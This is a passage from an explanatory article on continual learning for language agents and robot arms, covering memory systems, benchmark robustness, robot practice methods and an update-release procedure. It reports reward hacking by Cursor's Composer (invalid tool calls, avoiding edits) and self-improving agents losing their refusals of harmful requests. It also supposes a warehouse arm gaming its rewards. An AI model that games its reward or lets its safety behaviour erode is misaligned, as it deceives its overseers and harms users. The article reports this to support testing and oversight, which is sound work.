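| Notepad that the model rewrites | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.5% | 18.2% | $32 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 20.1% | $18 |
| Mem0, which retrieves ten stored memories | GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 20.2% | $18 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 4.6% | 8.6% | $63 |
| Notepad that the model rewrites | GPT-5.4 | 8.0% | 7.8% | $14 |

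Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. Their results clearly support this for ACE and the notepad, but Mem0's gain was the same as full history's with the same model. The longest stream has 120 problems, so keeping the full history was still practical, but it would not be after a year of warehouse orders. The models tested date from early 2026 and newer ones have replaced them, so the absolute scores are probably out of date.

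Some large losses also don't show in the averages. With Sonnet 4.6, the notepad raised the sales score from 4.3 to 10.1 out of 12, the best result on that stream, but in poker it cut winnings from 317 big blinds (the standard bet) to 115. The opponent's strategy changes four times in the poker stream, and notes about one strategy may have misled the agent against the next.

In the sales stream, one agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed frame, so it forecast flat sales for five years. After the next round, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth of about 16% a year. It had let one recent result outweigh years of evidence. In the disease stream, an agent had seen useful data in earlier studies but decided that 28 of the 36 patient groups did not apply to the current study. It gave them all the same survival estimate and earned almost nothing.

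Gains from memory can be hard to reproduce. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated experiments with two memory methods, shuffled the tasks, and found that improvement varied a lot between runs and depended heavily on task order. The usual order often happened to work as a helpful curriculum. Asawa and colleagues reduce this problem by averaging five runs for nearly every system, shuffling the order where the stream allows it.

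### Storing the wrong thing, or failing to find it

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) points out that a memory's designer must decide what to keep before knowing what later tasks will need. One response is to keep everything. In *Forget Freely, Grep Later*, Yang, Shi and Zhao (2026) gave an agent a complete text log of its history and a tool for searching it. The agent answered 95–97% of questions correctly on a recall test, compared with at most 21% for agents that summarised or deleted old material. On research tasks, which require more than recall, its advantage over summaries was only 8.8 percentage points.

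A full log doesn't help if the right entry never reaches the context. In *Continual-ARC*, a November 2026 benchmark, small puzzles return after a delay with new inputs, so the agent must remember the rule and can't reuse an old answer. One agent had stored the right rules, but its program selected only six entries before each puzzle. Lorica (2026) reports in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* that those six included the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when it was available.

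The blog post *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026) describes another agent that, by contrast, loaded stored skills on almost every return but saved no effort, because the skills contained only general advice. When instructed to keep one runnable program per puzzle, the same agents saved between 17% and 62% of the effort that learning could have saved. They could evidently write useful memories but did not do so by default.

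### How a frozen agent can still get worse

Clearing the memory of an agent with frozen weights restores the original agent exactly, which is rarely possible after training has changed shared weights. An engineer can also read the memory entries and delete bad ones. But the agent's behaviour also depends on its memory and tools, and when these change it can get worse at tasks it could do before. *EvoHarnessBench*, from Salesforce Research, adds tools, skills and specialist helpers to an agent in stages. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%, although the weights were the same and the agent carried no experience forward.

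Bad entries also persist until something removes them. *When Agent Skills Go Stale* (Soatto, 2026) tested stored skills before and after a change in the environment. Some skills that had helped before the change later lowered success by more than 10 percentage points, or raised costs by nearly 40%, compared with having no skill. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a separate test in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts had changed, while one with no memory scored 0.31. *The Memory Trap* (Lampinen, 2026) found that even accurate notes from harmless tasks can lead to unsafe behaviour later.

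Soatto's remedy is to save the checks that a skill passed when it worked, run them again later, and repair only the skills that fail. This method needs no description of what changed. In the best case, accuracy was 67 points higher than with the outdated skills. A warehouse robot arm could similarly test a stored grip on a spare part before each shift.

Memory suits information that the frozen policy can already act on. If the company moves the hoses to another shelf or finds that gaskets stick together in cold weather, a note can take effect at once without causing forgetting. A note is much less useful if a coiled hose needs a twist of the wrist that the policy has never produced. A language agent can do more with memory because it can store a program that combines many familiar steps, but the robot policy beneath it still has to carry out each movement. To teach the twist, the company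 has to train some weights, and it can use the arm's saved record of failed and successful attempts as training data.

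## Testing generalisation and approving updates in deployment

Suppose the warehouse company has retrained its arm on the saved attempts with coiled hoses. At the bench where the arm practised, the new version picks up 19 of 20 hoses, compared with 8 of 20 for the old version. The arm has clearly learned to handle hoses at that bench. Before the company installs the new version on every conveyor, it should run several other tests:

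| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks | Boxes, bottles and gaskets | Forgetting |
| Unseen tasks | Springs, which the arm never trains on | Loss of general ability |
| Changed conditions | A shifted camera, a new lamp, parts in another corner of the bin | Memorised images or positions |
| A new site | A second warehouse | Failure when many things change at once |
| A long sequence | The same tests after 10, 30 and 100 parts | Slow decline |
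| Repeated training | The same update with several random seeds | A lucky training run |

Twenty trials per task, as in the ACCRUE experiments on a real arm, are enough to detect a lost skill but not a small decline. An arm that succeeds 86% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 20. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%, the company would need about 300 attempts without a failure.

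Trials measure how good one trained network is, which is what the company needs to know before installing it. Judging the training method requires several training runs with different seeds, however many trials each network gets, because the method may produce a worse network at the next update.

### What a high LIBERO score leaves out

Much of the evidence on forgetting in vision-language-action models comes from LIBERO, where scores are now close to the maximum. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists recent results between 97.1% and 98.6%. Some models reach such scores without pre-training on robot data, so LIBERO can no longer show what that pre-training adds.

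A program can do nearly as well without training a policy. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built one that looks up similar moments in the demonstrations and repeats the actions recorded there. It succeeded 91.7% of the time. They also examined nine publicly available models and found that the models' actions stayed close to the demonstrations.

Copying works because the test tasks are the training tasks with tiny changes to the objects' starting positions. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested larger changes. OpenVLA and π0 both score above 90% on the standard test, but their success rates fell to zero when the objects started in different places. The newer π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time on one suite. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for the bottle's usual place and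 closed its gripper on air. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested seven kinds of change separately, using 10,030 modified tasks. The first three models in the table scored between 94% and 98% on the original tasks. RIPT-VLA had been trained with reinforcement learning. MCF-Proto, from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), describes movements relative to the current scene instead of in fixed coordinates. The table gives success rates in percent:

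| Change | Pi0 | OpenVLA-OFT | RIPT-VLA | OpenVLA-OFT, varied training | MCF-Proto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 55.2 | 92.8 | 69.7 |
| Robot's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 31.2 | 30.3 | 66.0 |
| Wording of the instruction | 58.8 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 85.8 | 80.1 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 88.4 | 94.9 | 98.3 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 91.6 | 93.9 | 93.3 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 73.5 | 89.3 | 84.0 |
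| Objects added or moved | 68.9 | 74.2 | 74.2 | 77.6 | 82.1 |

The fourth column shows results for OpenVLA-OFT after Fei and colleagues trained it on more than 20,000 extra recordings with varied scenes. It succeeded 92.8% of the time with a moved camera, compared with 55.6% for a similar model trained without these recordings. From a new starting pose, the difference was smaller, at 30.3% compared with 21.7%. They generated the recordings with the same tools as the tests, so the results provide little evidence of how the model would handle kinds of change they did not include.

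A second camera on the robot's wrist also helps. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera did far worse when the main camera moved, with a success rate of 10.4%.

Newer models are less fragile. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that one of them, ABot-M0, scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without extra training for the LIBERO-Plus tasks, 80.03% across all of them, which is still about one failure in five.

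The size of each change matters as much as its kind. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026) tests three levels of severity. GR00T-N1.7's success rate fell from 63% to 46% and then 29% as the camera shift grew, but stayed between 61% and 66.5% under brightness changes. LIBERO-Plus includes cameras at up to twice the original distance, far more than an accidental knock would cause. LIBERO-Plus also mixes moved objects with added ones, which probably helps explain why Pi0 scored 68.9% there and zero in LIBERO-PRO. The warehouse company should measure how much its cameras and bins move and test slightly beyond that range.

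#### Instructions and combined changes

The results for reworded instructions are misleadingly good. When Fei and colleagues left the instruction blank, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the LIBERO-Object tasks as it had with the original instructions. When they kept the scene but asked for a different object in it, success fell almost to zero, and the robot often carried out the original task. The model had apparently learned to recognise the task from the scene.

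Whether an agent follows its instruction matters for lifelong learning because most of the methods described earlier use the instruction to identify the task. If gaskets and hoses lie in the same bin, an arm that ignores its instruction may pick whichever part it associates with that bin. An engineer can check for this by giving the arm two different instructions for the same scene.

Changes can also reduce success more in combination than their separate effects suggest. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 97.1% of the time under the original conditions, 59.7% with only the camera moved, and 37.2% with only a new starting pose. If the two effects simply multiplied, success with both changes would be about 23%. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes and found that success was consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts. A second warehouse changes the camera, lighting and layout together,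 so the company can't approve the arm for it by testing each change separately at the first site.

The same limits apply to measures of forgetting. An NBT of zero on LIBERO means the robot can still do its old tasks in the old scenes. Learning a new skill could still make it more dependent on the exact position of a box without changing that score. The company should therefore repeat the changed-conditions tests on old parts after every update.

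### How reinforcement learning and imitation generalise

An arm that practises meets situations that its demonstrators avoided, so it might cope better with changes. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, tested this with OpenVLA on a simulated task, putting an object on a plate. One version imitated 16,000 demonstrations, by which point more demonstrations no longer helped. The other imitated only 140 and then practised with PPO. Both trained with varied tables, objects and positions. The last two columns give success as a share of each version's success under training conditions:

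| Condition | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Share kept, imitation | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | – | – |
| Unseen table | 71.9% | 84.4% | 92% | 90% |
| Strong texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% | 71% | 67% |
| Unseen object | 45.3% | 71.4% | 58% | 76% |
| New wording | 67.2% | 89.1% | 86% | 95% |
| Object and plate in unseen positions | 56.8% | 80.7% | 73% | 86% |
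| Unseen starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% | 43% | 85% |
| Object moves during the attempt | 28.6% | 74.5% | 37% | 79% |

Practice helped most when the robot had to move differently. When the changes were purely visual, the practising robot and the imitator lost a similar share of their success. The demonstrations came from a motion planner, which probably never dropped an object or missed a grasp, so the imitator had no examples of recovery. The practising robot made such mistakes and learned to correct them, and it also covered more of the workspace. Human demonstrations contain more mistakes, so the difference might be smaller with them. The experiment covered only one kind of task in simulation, with three seeds.

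By contrast, RIPT-VLA did no better than OpenVLA-OFT on any of the changes in the LIBERO-Plus table. One likely reason is that practice makes a robot robust only to the situations it meets. LIBERO's scenes hardly vary, and a policy that already succeeds nearly every time makes few mistakes to learn from. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it is a good reason to vary the positions of the parts and the arm during practice.

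Visual robustness seems to need its own training objectives. When *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) added such objectives to PPO, OpenVLA's average success with unseen textures, lighting, target poses and clutter rose from 77.9% to 87.0%.

### π∗0.6: improving a robot through its own work

The strongest field evidence comes from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) announced a vision-language-action model that had improved through practice on real robots, and Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026), in *π∗0.6*, describe the method, called Recap:

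1. A value function, trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, learns to predict how many steps remain until the task is done.
2. The program uses these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative".
3. The robot model trains on all the actions, good and bad, with the label as part of its text input.
4. Engineers fine-tune the model on demonstrations of one task, all labelled positive.
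5. The robot does the task. People mark each attempt as a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct a mistake.
6. Engineers retrain the value function and the robot model on all the data for that task, and may then repeat steps 5 and 6.

The label depends on the advantage, which measures how much better things went than the value function expected:

advantage = rewards over the next few steps + value after them − value now

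Each step gives a reward of −1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty. Suppose a robot is folding a box and the value function predicts 600 more steps. After 50 steps it predicts 500 more, so the advantage is −50 − 500 + 600 = 50. If the box had slipped and the prediction after those 50 steps were 620, the advantage would be −50 − 620 + 600 = −70. Actions with an advantage above a threshold for the task get the positive label.

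When deployed, the robot always receives the positive label. Suppose 30% of the recorded grips are hooks and 70% are pinches, and that 80% of the hooks and 20% of the pinches have a positive label. Hooks then make up 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or 63%, of the positive examples. A model that has learned the data well will hook 63% of the time when it receives the positive label, compared with 30% without a label. The technique resembles requesting a high return from a Decision Transformer, but a requested return can be far outside the range in the log, whereas the recordings contain many positive examples.

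The three kinds of data have different uses. Demonstrations give the robot a reasonable starting policy. Corrections show it how to recover from its own mistakes, and the program always labels them positive. The robot's unaided attempts supply examples of good and bad actions that no operator would think to demonstrate. Leaving out these attempts worsened the result on a laundry task.

#### Results

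Amin and colleagues tested a two-armed robot on making espresso, assembling boxes and folding laundry. Compared with fine-tuning on demonstrations alone, adding robot experience more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso and the most varied laundry task. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except that laundry task.

The robot became 50% more productive at folding T-shirts after two rounds of 300 attempts each, with no human corrections. Two rounds of 600 attempts also removed a particular mistake in folding collars, and the robot then succeeded 97% of the time. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. Successes per hour fell after the first round and rose sharply in the second. Even a method that works well overall can produce an update that makes the robot less productive, so every update needs its own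 test.

The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours and assembled boxes for use in a factory. These are impressive tests of endurance, but the main measurements came from the settings where the robot had collected its data, so these measurements are better evidence of reliability on a known job than of generalisation to a new site.

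#### How far this is lifelong learning

The robot doesn't learn while it works. Engineers collect a batch of attempts, retrain the model and install the new version. Each round takes an average of about 200 hours of computing on an H100 graphics processor, and people still have to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

Engineers also train a separate model for each task, such as making espresso or folding laundry. Every model starts from the same pre-trained weights and restarts from them each round. Amin and colleagues found that restarting helped avoid drift over several rounds. It also stops plasticity loss from building up, and keeping all the data for a task acts as replay. The espresso model never learns from laundry practice, though, and the main results don't include a test of whether it can still fold a shirt. Recap is good evidence that a large robot model can keep improving at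 one job, but it doesn't yet show that one model can accumulate skill at many.

A later factory deployment used similar batches. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes robots that guided cables and soldered on a working electric-motor line, with no fence between them and the workers. Engineers ran the first policies, recorded corrections where the policies failed, and retrained them. Some failures came from motor configurations missing from the original data. In others, the network used to detect success missed a finished job. A robot trained with that network's outputs as rewards would be penalised for jobs it had completed correctly.

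### Factory prediction models

*Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025) compares three ways to run a factory model that predicts whether a weld is good. A model with fixed weights got steadily worse as welding conditions changed, while one trained continuously with replay adapted. A third model updated only when the incoming data looked unfamiliar, and after about 20 batches it did roughly as well as the continuously trained one.

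The third approach would suit a company that has to test every update, because it makes fewer of them. However, these are prediction models. A wrong prediction about one weld doesn't change the next weld, whereas a robot arm that tips over a bin has to carry on with the bin tipped over. *InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for visual inspection in factories, warns that continually trained systems can accumulate errors if nobody closely monitors changes in production. The benchmark also leaves out some changes a real factory would face, such as new inspection hardware and quality standards. Leaving a model unchanged isn't automatically safe, but a good score after many updates in a prediction task is only indirect evidence of how well agents that act would handle updates.

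### Live users and exploited rewards

Software agents can go through this cycle much faster than robots. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding agent, Composer, on the reactions of real users. Cursor turns these reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the new version for regressions. If the results are good, it releases that version. A cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the training data comes from the current version of the model.

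In a comparison run with live users, the share of edits that stayed in the users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. The gains are modest, but real users are a harder test than a simulator.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards by making invalid tool calls on difficult tasks. The training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Suppose a successful edit earns 1 and a failed one earns −1. On a task where Composer would succeed 20% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0 because the example is discarded. Cursor fixed this by keeping those examples and counting them as failures.

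In another case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code that it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling, a problem that the reward alone would not have revealed, and changed the reward.

The warehouse company could make the same mistake. If its program discards attempts in which the camera loses sight of the part, the arm may learn to push difficult parts out of view. If the arm can hand an order to a person without a penalty, it may learn to hand over every bagged bolt. The company should count discarded attempts and handovers separately and investigate when either number rises.

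Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide from real users than in a simulated benchmark. That is reasonable for behaviour that quickly annoys users, but less convincing for damage that appears weeks later or falls on someone other than the user giving feedback.

### When safety declines as an agent improves

An agent can also lose safe behaviour that its rewards never measured. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested language-model agents before and after several kinds of self-improvement. In one experiment, a coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary software problems, while its weights stayed fixed. Its refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

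Training the weights also reduced safety, which is a form of catastrophic forgetting. Shao and colleagues tested two models every 10 steps as the models trained on problems they had generated. The share of safe responses declined gradually over 200 steps, even though self-generated data need not contain anything harmful. An agent trained to use a computer no longer tended to avoid phishing sites.

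Safety could decline suddenly in agents with memory. A simulated customer-service agent behaved safely for about 50 rounds. It then gave a refund for an unreasonable request, received a high rating and began to associate refunds with good ratings. By round 60 its safety had collapsed. The test had only 10 questions at each stage, so the timing is uncertain, but an audit every 100 rounds could still have come too late.

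The remedies helped only partly. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training after self-improvement raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may behave better. In some tests, the researchers wrote the misleading memories themselves, so these tests show that the agents were vulnerable but not how often such memories would arise in normal use. Still, the results justify repeating safety tests after every change to an agent's weights, memory or tools.

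### A release procedure

The warehouse company could approve each update as follows. The numerical limits are examples, and the company should choose its own before seeing any results.

1. **Freeze a test set.** Include old parts, held-out parts such as springs, changed cameras and positions, and starts from late in each task. Add safety tests, such as a hand entering the bin area in a simulator. Never train on any of these. Keep some of them for occasional use, because choosing the best of many updates on the same tests gradually overfits them. When the arm learns a new part, add tests for it and leave the old ones unchanged.
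2. **Compare the new version with the current one.** Run both on the same day, in the same scenes and in mixed order, so that a change in lighting affects both equally. Detecting a fall from 95% to 90% with 80% probability takes about 430 trials of each version, or seven hours each at one trial a minute. A simulator can do most of this if its results agree with those of the real arm.
3. **Look at each part separately.** An average can hide one lost skill among a hundred. But with 50 trials per part and a true success rate of 90%, two or three parts in a hundred will seem to get at least 12 points worse by chance. Retest those parts with new trials before rejecting the update.
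4. **Start with a limited rollout.** Install the new version on one conveyor and assign orders at random between it and a conveyor that runs the old version. Record dropped parts, damage, time per order, discarded attempts and handovers to people, as well as the reward.
5. **Set conditions for going back.** For example, restore the old version at once after any unsafe movement, or if success over 500 orders is more than 3 points below the old version's. With both near 95%, a gap that large would seldom arise by chance, and a false alarm costs little because the old version was already good enough to use.
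6. **Save everything needed to go back.** This includes the weights, the statistics that rescale the robot's movements, the stored memories and the tools. Restoring only the weights would leave a harmful memory in place. Check the data that the faulty version collected before using any of it for training, since it may contain the exploited behaviour.
7. **Keep testing after the full release.** Repeat the frozen tests on a schedule and run the old version now and then for comparison. If only the new version has got worse, go back. If both have, the cause is probably in the warehouse, such as a camera that someone has moved, and going back will not fix it.
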